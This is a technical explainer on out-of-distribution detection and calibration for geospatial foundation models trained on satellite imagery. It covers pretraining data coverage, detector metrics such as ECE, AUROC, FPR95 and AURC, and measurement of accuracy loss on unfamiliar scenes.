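# Out-of-distribution detection in geospatial foundation models

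## Geospatial foundation models, unfamiliar scenes and measures of confidence

A geospatial foundation model (GFM) is a large neural network that is trained once on satellite imagery and then used as the starting point for many mapping tasks, such as outlining floods, burn scars or maize fields. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs unlike the data a model learned from. GFMs need it because people use them all over the world, but the training data is thin for some regions, seasons and events. Doerksen and Kerner's *EarthShift* tested eight GFMs on real changes in time, place, scale and sensor, and found that they performed around 20% worse on the unfamiliar data. A model's reported confidence often stays high when its performance drops, so users get no warning and a bad flood map looks much like a good one.

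### From satellite bands to a map

An image from the European Sentinel-2 satellites has 13 spectral bands, compared with three colour channels in a photograph. The bands run from visible light into the infrared, where healthy leaves, wet soil and fresh burns stand out better than in visible light. Sentinel-1, a sister mission, uses radar, which works through cloud and at night. A geospatial foundation model takes in some or all of these bands, often for several dates.

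Images are plentiful, but few are labelled, because someone has to outline a flood by hand or visit a field to record the crop. Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TESSERA v2* that existing labels tend to come from particular regions and seasons. Developers therefore use self-supervision to pretrain the encoder (the part that turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding). In self-supervision, the network trains on a task whose answer is already in the imagery.

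In masked reconstruction, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. In contrastive learning, it receives two views of the same scene, cropped differently or taken in different seasons, and training pulls their embeddings together while pushing the embeddings of other images away. In self-distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives another view of the same scene. The teacher changes too, usually as a slow-moving average of the student. Unlike contrastive learning, self-distillation doesn't push the embeddings of other images away.

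TESSERA, a model from the University of Cambridge, uses a related method called Barlow Twins. For each pixel, training takes two random samples of the dates on which satellites observed it during a year and computes an embedding from each. It then correlates each number in one embedding with each number in the other across many pixels, pushing the correlation towards one for numbers in the same position and towards zero for all other pairs. As a result, the embedding stays much the same whichever dates were cloud-free, and its numbers do not duplicate one another.

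These pretraining methods overlap. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) classifies three of the best-known GFMs as reconstruction-based but notes that one of them, OlmoEarth, adds a contrastive term. The choice of method also affects OOD detection, because contrastive learning, self-distillation and Barlow Twins all train the encoder to ignore certain differences between images. A detector that relies on the embeddings cannot use differences they no longer carry to flag an unfamiliar scene.

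After pretraining, a user collects labelled examples and trains a task head on top of the encoder. The usual practice is to freeze the encoder, leaving its weights as they are. For classification the head can be as small as one matrix and one offset:

probabilities = softmax(Wz + b)

Here z is the embedding, W has one row for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. To draw a map, a decoder does something similar for every pixel. Heads are normally small, but in *SHRUG-FM*, Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025) put a decoder of about 41 million parameters on an encoder of about 23 million to make sure that a weak decoder was not causing the failures they were studying.

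Many users no longer run an encoder. The developer runs it globally and publishes one embedding per pixel per year, and the user trains a small classifier on those embeddings. This is convenient and takes the user little compute, but the user cannot tell from a yearly embedding whether it was based on forty clear observations of the pixel or four. Coverage can also be incomplete. dClimate's *How We Re-Engineered the TESSERA Embeddings Inference Pipeline* (2026) describes processing the 2017–2025 archive everywhere except Antarctica.

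Five models in use in late 2026 show the range:

- Ai2's *OlmoEarth v1.3*, which the non-profit institute released in October 2026, turns a year of Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Landsat data into 128 numbers for every 10-metre pixel, and its weights and pretraining data are open.
- TESSERA fuses Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical data into yearly 10-metre embeddings, as ESA's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth* (2026) explains; users of the newer version can cut the 128 numbers down to as few as 16.
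- AlphaEarth Foundations condenses optical, radar, laser and climate data into 64 numbers per 10-metre square, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025); the embeddings are public but the weights are not.
- Prithvi-EO-2.0, from IBM and NASA, is a masked-reconstruction encoder for imagery from several dates, which users download and adapt.
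- TerraMind, from IBM and ESA, learns by reconstruction across several types of data, so that it can relate radar to optical imagery.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A scene is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from the same source as the reference data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A scene can be out-of-distribution in two broad ways.

Covariate shift changes what the inputs look like but not what the labels mean. For example, a flood mapper trained on clear summer images may receive a hazy winter image, in which water should still be labeled as water. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, highlight a less obvious form called subpopulation shift, in which every type of scene was present in training but the proportions change. A season or region that made up 2% of the training data may make up half of the images the model receives after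 deployment.

Semantic shift occurs when an image shows something for which the model has no label. Ekim and colleagues produced it with EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-cover classes, by training a model on nine classes and testing it on the tenth. A model trained without the "highway" class still divides its probabilities among the other nine, so any label it assigns to a highway is wrong.

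Researchers also distinguish between near and far shifts, meaning small and large departures, but satellite papers define these terms differently. Ekim and colleagues call a geographic change within one satellite source a near shift, and a change to another satellite or type of image a far shift. Lehmann and colleagues call a distinctly different region a far shift and use "near" only for the same scenes and sensors seen through cloud, noise or blur. A move from western to eastern Europe with the same satellite is therefore near in the first paper and arguably far in the second. A claim that a detector handles near shifts is hard to interpret without knowing which shifts its developers tested.

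More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether detectors should flag covariate shift at all. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for ordinary photographs, includes a test in which images with a changed appearance count as in-distribution and the detector should flag only new classes. This makes sense if the classifier can handle the altered images, but it transfers poorly to satellite work. A flood-mapping model has the same two classes, water and land, everywhere, and its errors come mostly from inputs that look different.

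*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes OOD detection from the search for outliers, which can be rare but legitimate members of the training distribution. A glacier may be one image in ten thousand in a global dataset and still belong there. It is unclear whether the model learned much from that image, but in practice a GFM user will want the glacier flagged either way.

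### Two reference sets

Whether a scene is familiar depends on the data it is compared with. A GFM's encoder learns from the pretraining imagery and its task head from the labelled examples, and these two datasets can be very different.

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues built a burn-scar mapper whose encoder was pretrained on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 imagery of 250,000 locations around the world. Its head was trained on 485 labelled images, all of the United States. A burn in Portugal could therefore resemble many of the pretraining images but none of the head's training examples.

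A scene can also be common in the head's training data but rare in the pretraining data. The same researchers trained a flood head on WorldFloods, a collection of 509 satellite scenes of flood events, so that head's training data includes many inundated towns. An archive of routine satellite passes contains few, though it may include the same town when it was dry. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues make the more general point that disasters and land-use change can make a known location unfamiliar.

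Published detectors differ in which dataset they compare a scene with. SHRUG-FM uses the pretraining data, whereas the method of Ekim and colleagues uses the task model's training data. A low score from one detector does not show how the scene compares with the other dataset, so a report that a scene is "out of distribution" needs to specify which distribution it means. A user who can check only one dataset has checked only half the system. Users of precomputed embeddings can usually check the labelled data, because they collected it. Gaps in the pretraining data are harder to identify, and not every developer publishes the information needed to find them.

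### Unusual, unsure and wrong

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three questions as one. Is the scene unusual? Is the model unsure? Is the prediction wrong?

Suppose a flood-mapping model's labelled examples all come from European rivers. Given an image of Saharan dunes, which looks like nothing in those examples, the model correctly gives "no water" a probability of 0.99. It then receives an image of a ploughed field beside one of the rivers in its training data. The scene is ordinary, but the field is under a thin sheet of brown floodwater that closely resembles wet soil, and the model wrongly gives "no water" a probability of 0.99 again. A detector of unusual scenes would send the dunes to a human analyst but not the flooded field, and a detector based on low confidence would flag neither.

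Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a common distance measure on its internal features to pick out pictures of dogs. The method did barely better than chance. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Scores based on uncertainty fail for a different reason: a classifier can be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous input, and confident in the wrong label for an unfamiliar one. They conclude that such detectors measure the wrong thing, and that larger models and more data do not fix this.

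The argument concerns classifiers that learned only from labelled classes, which describes a GFM's task head quite well. A self-supervised encoder is more likely to keep features that a three-class classifier would discard, so distances between its embeddings could be more informative. Those distances still measure how unusual a scene is, and whether the model is more likely to fail on unusual scenes has to be tested for each task.

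Which question matters depends on the task. Unusual scenes are useful for deciding where to collect new labels, but someone about to send a flood map to a rescue service needs to find where the map is wrong. In that case, unusualness and uncertainty are useful only to the extent that they predict errors.

A map is rarely right or wrong as a whole, so "wrong" also needs a definition. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues score each map by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For burn scars, precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly burnt, and recall is the share of burnt pixels that the model flagged. They call a map a failure if its F1 is below 0.6 for burn scars and floods, or below 0.5 for landslides, which are harder to map. By this rule, 33% of the burn-scar maps, 21% of the flood maps and 53% of the landslide maps in their test set fail. A stricter threshold would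 raise all three figures even if the models stayed the same.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the highest probability the head assigns to any class. If it gives "water" 0.90 and "land" 0.10, the confidence is 0.90. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about nine in ten predictions made at 0.90 confidence are right.

Suppose a user trains a classifier in one region and runs it on 100 scenes from that region. Its mean confidence is 0.90 and it classifies 88 scenes correctly, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.02. The user then runs it on 100 scenes from another country. Mean confidence is still 0.90, but it classifies only 60 scenes correctly, so the gap is 0.30. The user needs labels for the new scenes to detect this larger gap, and usually does not have them.

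This difference, mean confidence minus accuracy, is the signed gap; a positive value means overconfidence. It can hide errors that cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids that by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence (Lehmann and colleagues use 15 of equal width) and averaging the size of the gap in each:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

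In the earlier example of 100 scenes at home, 88 predictions are right. If every prediction has a confidence of exactly 0.90, they all fall in one bin and ECE is 0.02. ECE can be higher with the same mean confidence and the same number right. If 50 scenes have a confidence of 0.95 with 43 right, and the other 50 have a confidence of 0.85 with 45 right, the first bin is overconfident by 0.09 and the second is underconfident by 0.05. ECE is then 0.07, more than three times the signed gap of 0.02. For segmentation, the same calculation uses pixels instead of scenes.

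A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores do not separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. As Lehmann and colleagues observe, a predictor that outputs the base rate for every input is calibrated but uninformative. In the example abroad, a model that reported 0.60 for all 100 scenes would have an ECE of zero, but its user could not tell which 40 answers were wrong.

### Scoring a detector

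Finding those 40, or the strange scenes, requires a score that ranks scenes. The most common measure of how well a score ranks them is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Ekim and colleagues held out one EuroSAT class at a time, their detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 for seas and lakes and 0.56 for highways. Open water looks like nothing else in the dataset, while highway images also contain fields, houses and trees, which belong to the other classes.

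AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but a real system has to use one. FPR95 is the share of negative cases that raise a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the true cases. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.95. For the highways, FPR95 was 0.88.

Papers differ, however, on which scenes count as positive. If unfamiliar scenes do, the threshold is set to catch 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of familiar scenes wrongly flagged. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the opposite convention, which is common in the OOD literature. There, the threshold accepts 95% of familiar scenes, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar scenes wrongly accepted. The medical benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) treats unfamiliar images as positive for AUROC but still sets the FPR95 threshold to accept 95% of familiar images.

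The choice of convention can change FPR95 a great deal. Suppose there are 100 familiar scenes and 100 strange ones, and that 90 of the strange scenes are obvious while the other ten have scores that look just like those of familiar scenes. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar scenes also accepts nearly all of the ten lookalikes but none of the obvious strange scenes, so FPR95 is about 0.10. A threshold that catches 95 strange scenes has to catch five of the lookalikes, which means flagging about half of the familiar scenes, so FPR95 is about 0.50. The detector and data are the same in both cases, and AUROC is 0.95 under either convention. It helps to ask for both FPR95 figures, because the first measures missed strange scenes, which matter to a user worried about missed floods, and the second measures false alarms, which matter to the analyst who has to read them.

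The positive cases in an AUROC calculation can be either unfamiliar scenes or failed predictions. An AUROC of 0.80 for separating unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones does not imply an AUROC of 0.80 for separating failed predictions from successful ones, or vice versa.

### Coverage, risk and AURC

Some systems, SHRUG-FM among them, use such scores to abstain, passing doubtful scenes to a person. They need a measure that takes in both how much work the model still does and how well it does it. Coverage is the share of scenes on which the model predicts. Risk is the failure rate among those scenes. With g(x) equal to 1 when the system accepts scene x and 0 when it abstains:

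Coverage = average of g(x) over all scenes

Risk = share of failures among the scenes with g(x) = 1

At full coverage, the risk in the example abroad is 0.40. If we discard 50 of the 100 scenes at random, the discarded half contains, on average, 20 of the 40 failures. That leaves 20 failures among the 50 scenes kept, so the risk is still 0.40. The same holds for any number of discarded scenes, because a random subset has, on average, the same failure rate as the whole.

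A perfect score would discard the 40 failures first and reach a risk of zero at a coverage of 0.60. Real scores fall between this and random discarding, or do worse than random. The area under the curve of risk against coverage, AURC, summarises a score's performance in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the simplest way to read it, as the average of the risks at evenly spaced levels of coverage. Random discarding keeps the risk near the base failure rate at every level of coverage, so its AURC is roughly that rate. A single random ordering of a small test set will deviate from this rate, especially at low coverage, so Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues average 100 random orderings. Given their base failure rates, a score needs an AURC below about 0.33 for burn scars, 0.21 for floods and 0.53 for landslides to beat random discarding. A score with a higher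 AURC tends to discard the good maps first.

AURC cannot be compared across tasks without that mark. Abroad, with 40 failures in 100, even a perfect ordering has an AURC of about 0.095, because at high coverage some failures have to stay in. At home, with 12 failures, drawing lots gives 0.12. Perfection abroad and guesswork at home come out almost level. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, rescales the measure to remove most of this effect:

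relative AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) / (random AURC − perfect AURC)

On the rescaled measure, zero is a perfect ordering and one is a random ordering. An AURC of 0.25 on scenes from abroad becomes about 0.51, so that confidence score is roughly halfway between random and perfect.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises AURC for giving too much weight to failures at high confidence, a problem that rescaling does not fix. Suppose one scene in a test set of 100 fails. If the score ranks it as the least trustworthy, it counts only at full coverage and adds 0.0001 to the AURC. If the score ranks it as the most trustworthy, it counts at every level of coverage and adds about 0.052, some 500 times as much. That weighting may suit a user who worries most about confident errors. But in a small test set, such as the 68 scenes in the landslide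 test set of Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues, one or two scenes can determine which detector looks best. The risk at the coverage a user intends to run depends less on single scenes and is easier to explain to the people who act on the maps.

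## Checking which places and conditions the pretraining data covered

Developers pretrain each GFM on only part of the satellite archive, so they have to choose which places and dates to include. A user can first find out how they chose, plot the image locations, and list the regions, seasons and events with few images. This takes no labels and no access to the model. Two experiments suggest that gaps in the pretraining data predict where a GFM will fail less reliably than people often assume.

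### How developers choose locations

Much of the archive is repetitive. *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring* (theaieconomy) quotes Redmon, one of OlmoEarth's developers, as saying that more images barely help unless the sampling changes too. Developers disagree about how to sample. *Pretrain Where?* (Kaur, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) lists nine models and datasets, some built around cities, some on a regular grid and some balanced by land cover or by biome (a broad ecological zone such as tundra or savanna).

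SSL4EO-S12 is a public dataset of roughly 250,000 locations with four seasonal images each. Its developers drew the locations from within about 50 km of the world's 10,000 largest cities and dropped those that overlapped. Purohit, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* that this approach assumes land cover varies most near cities. Tundra, deep desert and the interiors of large forests hardly appear in the dataset.

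SSL4Eco also has about 250,000 locations in four seasons, but its developers spread them over land at least 23 km apart. Other developers have pretrained on FMoW, a collection of images of sites such as solar farms and amusement parks. Kaur and colleagues give the percentage of each dataset that comes from each continent, though the published percentages do not quite add up to 100%.

| Continent | FMoW | SSL4Eco |
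|---|---|---|
| Asia | 21% | 32% |
| Africa | 9% | 21% |
| Europe | 35% | 7% |
| North America | 23% | 17% |
| South America | 8% | 12% |
| Oceania | 2% | 5% |

An even grid samples each region roughly in proportion to its land area. Relative to that proportion, FMoW has five times as many European images and less than half as many African ones. But an even grid captures few images of rare habitats, because a habitat that covers 0.1% of the land gets only about 0.1% of the images.

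Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, chose training tiles to balance land cover. They started from about 18,000 land tiles, each some 110 km across. For each land-cover class, they sampled 100 of the 500 tiles with the most of that class. They added 1,000 tiles that contain about 60% of the world's urban area and 1,000 with very mixed land cover, then added tiles to cover missing ecoregions, which are finer units than biomes. Of 846 ecoregions, 712 appear in three or more tiles, and 68 are left out because they cover too little of any tile. The final training set has 3,028 tiles, about a sixth of the original set. Including so many urban tiles over-represented farmland, because farms surround cities.

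OlmoEarth's locations come from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *OlmoEarth*, picked 120 kinds of feature, from roads to geothermal power plants, and listed every 2.56 km-wide square containing each kind. They sampled up to 10,000 squares per kind, which gave 285,288 locations. Each has up to 12 monthly images from one year, chosen at random between 2016 and 2024. Rare features are much better represented than they would be on an even grid, but the dataset excludes any square where volunteers have mapped none of the 120 kinds of feature.

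*TESSERA* (Jaffer, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder pretrained on about 800 million pixels, taken every 200 metres from 3,012 tiles around the world. Ball and colleagues used about 14 billion pixels for the second version. Pixels from the same tile tend to be alike, so the number of tiles is a better guide than the number of pixels to how many different places the encoder learned from.

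Other developers combine several rules for choosing locations. *TerraFM* (2025) describes a dataset that starts from a 10 km global grid called Major TOM and samples locations on land by land cover, climate zone and world region. The ELLIOT project used the same grid but chose locations by clustering their AlphaEarth embeddings, so even nearby places count as different if their satellite data differs.

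### What filtering removes

Pretraining data may include a location only on clear, uneventful days. Szwarcman and colleagues discarded every sample with more than 20% cloudy pixels. For OlmoEarth v1.3, Ai2 used the least cloudy image of each month. TESSERA's developers removed cloudy dates pixel by pixel. Such filters leave persistently cloudy regions with fewer observations and make hazy scenes rare everywhere. Jaffer and colleagues argue that encoders pretrained on cloud-filtered images become biased towards ideal conditions. By contrast, *THOR* (2026) describes a dataset whose developers deliberately included cloudy images because users will run the model on them.

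Ice, desert and sea are underrepresented for other reasons. Szwarcman and colleagues removed tiles in central Greenland that had persistent artefacts, and lost others in Greenland and Antarctica because of poor quality or coverage. They also reduced the number of images of pure sea and desert, partly because very low or high reflectance made training unstable. Coverage of the sea varies widely between models, which matters more for mapping oil slicks than any difference in land coverage. *TerraFM* removed 98% of ocean tiles, while *THOR* reserved 20% of its tiles for the ocean.

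Most short disasters are missing from the pretraining data because no sampled image happened to coincide with them. Prithvi-EO-2.0 was pretrained on sequences of four images taken one to six months apart, with at most ten sequences per patch of ground, so its data includes at most 40 images of any one place between 2014 and 2023. If a town flooded once in that decade, for five days, and the image dates were random, the chance that any of the 40 shows the flood is about 5%. Filtering out cloudy images lowers that chance further, because floods tend to come with rain.

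### Drawing the map

Mapping is easiest when the developer publishes the data, as Ai2 does for OlmoEarth under an open licence. The user lays an equal-area grid over the region of interest and counts the pretraining locations in each cell, then counts the images by month and year. Public maps of land cover and ecoregions allow the same counts by type of landscape. A simple ratio helps to decide what goes on the list of thin spots:

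coverage ratio = share of pretraining images showing a landscape / share of the user's own scenes showing it

If mangroves make up 30% of the user's scenes and 0.5% of the pretraining images, the ratio of the pretraining share to the user's share is about 0.02. But 0.5% of OlmoEarth's locations would still be more than 1,400 places, so it is useful to report the count with the ratio.

The labelled examples also need a coverage map, which usually has larger gaps than the one for the pretraining data. In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, Tulbure and colleagues (2026) used a flood mapper whose labelled training set has 446 images from 11 floods. Eleven floods can cover only a few of the possible combinations of season, terrain and flood type.

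### Does thin coverage cause failure?

Purohit and colleagues tested how much the geographic mix of the pretraining data matters, using two GFMs. Presto takes satellite measurements of one pixel over time, and its task was to tell cropland from other land. SatCLIP takes only a latitude and longitude, and its task was to predict which of 14 biomes a place belongs to. They pretrained a separate version of each model on each of five equally sized datasets: random points on land, equal numbers of points from each continent, equal numbers from each biome, points in intact forest only, and points around large cities. A sixth version had no pretraining. For each continent, they then trained classifiers on 100 labelled examples, tested them on the same continent and averaged the F1 over 50 repeats.

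The three global mixes scored within 0.03 of one another on every continent in both tasks. Forest-only pretraining was worse than no pretraining on four of the six continents, though for crops the difference was only 0.01 to 0.02. Presto did as well with the city-centred mix as with the global mixes, but SatCLIP did not. In North America, SatCLIP's F1 was 0.61 with the city-centred mix, the same as without pretraining, compared with 0.77 with random points.

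A likely reason is that SatCLIP's only input is a location, so any region missing from the pretraining data leaves a gap in the inputs it was trained on. Presto relies mainly on how a pixel changes over the year, and a maize field far from any city can look much like one near a city. Most GFMs used for mapping resemble Presto in this respect, although some versions of Prithvi-EO-2.0 also take coordinates as an optional input. In both tasks, the differences between mixes shrank once the classifiers had thousands of labels.

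Kaur and colleagues went further and left out whole continents. They pretrained SatMAE, a masked-reconstruction model, seven times on about 700,000 Sentinel-2 images. Six runs each used images from a single continent, and the seventh used equal numbers from all six. They then froze the encoder, trained small heads for four groups of tasks, and tested them on global data. The last column averages six tasks from GEO-Bench, a collection of satellite benchmarks.

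| Pretraining images | Site type (accuracy) | Population density (R²) | Land cover (F1) | GEO-Bench (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe only | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| North America only | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| South America only | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Asia only | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| All continents equally | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Oceania only | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
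| Africa only | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| No pretraining | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The encoder pretrained only on Europe did better than the one pretrained on the global mix in every evaluation. The ranking of the pretraining sets stayed much the same even when the researchers trained and tested the heads on one continent at a time. On African scenes, the encoder pretrained only on Europe did better than the one pretrained only on Africa. North America was the only continent where pretraining on local images worked better than pretraining on European ones. Even after the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on 700,000 labelled images, the best and worst pretraining sets still differed by more than 10 percentage points.

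To explain the ranking, Kaur and colleagues compared several measures of diversity. One of them, spectral entropy, describes how varied the pixel values are within an image. For each band, they sort the pixels into 100 bins by value and compute

H = − sum over bins of p × log p

where p is the share of pixels in the bin. They average H over the bands of an image and then over all images in the dataset. Bare sand fills a few bins and scores low, while a patchwork of fields, woods and roofs fills many. The African dataset averages 1.61 and the European one 2.46, which correspond to about 5 and 12 equally filled bins.

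Across ten pretraining datasets (the study's own seven plus FMoW, SSL4EO-S12 and SSL4Eco), spectral entropy had a correlation of 0.84 with average performance. The correlations for the spread of images over continents, biomes and land-cover types were 0.42, 0.43 and 0.30, and none was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against judging a dataset by its spread over continents, but weaker evidence that spectral entropy is the cause. The comparison covers only ten datasets and one model design. The measure also ignores differences between images, so 700,000 copies of one intricate image would score very well. The choice of tasks may have helped Europe too, since familiarity with built-up land helps with both recognising built sites and estimating population, and two of the six GEO-Bench tasks contain only European images. The African images came from random points on a continent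 with a lot of desert, so their poor results probably have more to do with blank images than with African farmland.

Purohit and colleagues recommend globally balanced pretraining data, which seems to conflict with the other paper's findings. But they never tried pretraining on a single continent, and their worst-performing mix was intact forest, which looks fairly uniform from above. Low spectral entropy might explain that result for SatCLIP, which learns from image patches. It cannot explain Presto's result in the same way, because Presto works on single pixels.

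Both experiments leave out the riskiest case for OOD detection, which is mapping a new country with a head trained elsewhere. Whenever the researchers tested a continent on its own, the heads had labels from that continent. Without local labels, accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the encoder's pretraining data. Neither paper reports whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

### When the developer does not release the locations

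*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann et al., 2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. Twenty-six describe their pretraining data only in general terms, such as "Sentinel-2", so a user can't map its coverage. The other 126 name at least one dataset, but 94 of them use a combination that no other paper uses, so a coverage map made for one model can rarely be reused for another. Model weights are missing for 59 papers (39%), although 29 of those provide code.

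The researchers extracted these facts with language models and checked disagreements by hand. In a separate check of 37 papers, human annotators agreed with 89% of the extracted entries. The audit does not include the number of developers who release coordinates. A named dataset can be private, or the developers may have used only part of it, so the number of models whose pretraining locations a user can map is probably well below 126.

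What a user can do depends on what the paper discloses:

- If it names a public dataset, the user can download that dataset's coordinates and apply any filters the paper describes.
- If it gives only a sampling rule, the user can apply the rule to public maps. For a city-centred dataset, that means drawing 50 km circles around the 10,000 largest cities. The result shows where images could have come from, which is enough to find the places that the rule excludes.
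- If it gives neither, an open dataset from the same satellites can stand in. It shows how rare a type of scene is on Earth, but not what the developer filtered out.

AlphaEarth belongs in the last group, since Ball and colleagues note that its training procedure is unpublished. Its public embeddings can't be used to work out which places the training data covered, because they cover the whole globe, including places that contributed nothing to training. Users can also ask the developer for image counts per tile and month, which are enough to make a coverage map. A company that cannot share its images may be willing to share the counts.

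### What a coverage map can and cannot predict

A coverage map is most useful for deciding where to test. If a user can label 200 scenes, it is sensible to start with the regions and seasons that have little pretraining data, because the developers' own tests may have missed them too. The map also shows fairly directly where a model like SatCLIP may be unreliable, because its input is the location itself.

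A map of pretraining locations cannot rank regions by error rate. In an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, an encoder pretrained on no African images outperformed one pretrained on 700,000 of them when both were tested on African scenes. Some detectors score each scene by the density of nearby pretraining locations. This result is a reason to test such scores on real failures before relying on them. The map also cannot flag a new event, such as a flood, in a well-covered place.

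Nobody has yet shown whether a map of the encoder's pretraining data or a map of the labelled data better predicts errors. Both experiments changed the pretraining images and kept the labels local. To settle this, someone would have to keep the encoder fixed and vary where the labels come from.

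## Measuring how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar scenes

A coverage map shows where to test a GFM but not how accurate it will be there. To measure the drop in accuracy, a user needs labels for two sets of scenes, one that resembles the task head's training data and one that does not. The drop is the difference between the scores on the two sets. Two 2026 studies of flood mapping with Prithvi models found drops of about 6% and about 45%. Much of the difference between those figures comes from how the studies chose scenes and reference maps.

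### Choosing the scenes

Most developers test on a random share of the labelled scenes. If a user labels 1,000 tiles along one river and sets aside 200 at random, nearly every test tile has a neighbour in the training set with the same soil, crops and weather. The score is then a fair measure of in-distribution accuracy, or how well the model maps more of the same river, but a poor guide to its accuracy in another country.

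The simplest way to get an OOD score is to hold out a whole region. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) does this for five tasks: estimating biomass, soil nitrogen, soil organic carbon and soil pH, and predicting which of 100 mammal species live in a place. One test set contains every African tile. The training tiles and a second, randomly chosen test set come from the rest of the world, so the gap between the two test scores shows how much performance falls on a new continent.

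A single held-out region can be unusually hard or easy, so leave-one-region-out testing trains the model several times, leaving out a different region each time. *Assessing Geo-Foundational Models for Flood Inundation Mapping* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) used this method with five regions.

The other option is to train on one dataset and test on another that has the same task but a different source, period, place or sensor. This is close to what happens when someone applies a published model to new images. But two teams of annotators rarely draw the edge of a flood the same way, so part of the drop in accuracy can come from differences in the labels.

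With either method, accuracy may fall because the new scenes are harder, not because they are unfamiliar. Training a second head on labels from the new region helps separate the two effects. Suppose a head trained in Europe scores 0.80 in Europe and 0.55 in West Africa, and a head trained on the same number of West African labels scores 0.60 in West Africa. The lack of local labels then accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.25 loss, and collecting more of them is unlikely to bring the score near 0.80.

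### Drops, ratios and effective robustness

The simplest measure of the loss is a subtraction, and dividing by the familiar score makes it comparable across tasks:

relative loss = (score on familiar scenes − score on unfamiliar scenes) / score on familiar scenes

A fall in score from 0.80 to 0.64 is an absolute loss of 0.16 and a relative loss of 20%, but neither figure is enough to choose a model. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 artificial corruptions, such as haze, blur and rotation, to high-resolution optical images and subtracted each model's average score on the corrupted images from its score on the clean ones. When the task was to outline objects, GeoRSCLIP had the smallest drop, at 5 points, and averaged 46 on the corrupted images. ScaleMAE dropped 9 points but still averaged 60, so a user who chose the model with the smallest drop would get a worse map.

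Part of the problem is that a model's accuracy on familiar scenes helps to predict its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. *Effective robustness* measures what is left after allowing for that. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced it for ordinary photographs. The researchers take a set of standard models, plot each one's accuracy on the shifted test set against its accuracy on the standard one, and fit a curve β through the points. Then:

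effective robustness = accuracy on shifted test set − β(accuracy on standard test set)

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch as the standard models. Its β is a straight line when both accuracies are on a probit scale, where probit is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. If the line lowers every probit value by 0.5, it predicts that a model with 0.70 accuracy on the standard test will get 0.51 on the shifted test, and that one with 0.90 will get 0.78. The first loses 0.19 and the second 0.12, but neither is more robust than expected if both match the predictions. The line predicts 0.70 for a GFM with 0.85 on the standard test, so if the GFM gets 0.74 on the shifted test, its effective robustness is 0.04.

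A change to a model can raise its effective robustness without improving its accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, by lowering its accuracy on familiar ones. The 2020 paper therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted test set.

The assumption that the same data is familiar to every model is also harder to defend for GFMs. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the original score relies on a single in-distribution test set. A network trained from scratch has only its labelled data as a reference for what is familiar, whereas a GFM also has its pretraining data.

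The choice of baseline can determine whether a foundation model appears more robust. Dasgupta and Zouaidi (2026), in *Do Geospatial Foundation Models Improve SAR-Based Flood Mapping?*, trained three models on radar images of 43 floods and tested them on a second flood dataset. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the area marked in both the predicted and true maps divided by the area marked in either, and mean IoU is the average over the classes. All three models scored about 0.82 on the first dataset. On the second, Prithvi scored 0.768, SegFormer (a smaller transformer built for segmentation) 0.772, and U-Net (a convolutional network that is the usual choice for flood mapping) 0.712. Prithvi's score therefore fell by about 6% and U-Net's by about 13%. Prithvi's pretraining looks like a clear gain in robustness when the baseline is U-Net, but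 not when it is SegFormer.

### EarthShift

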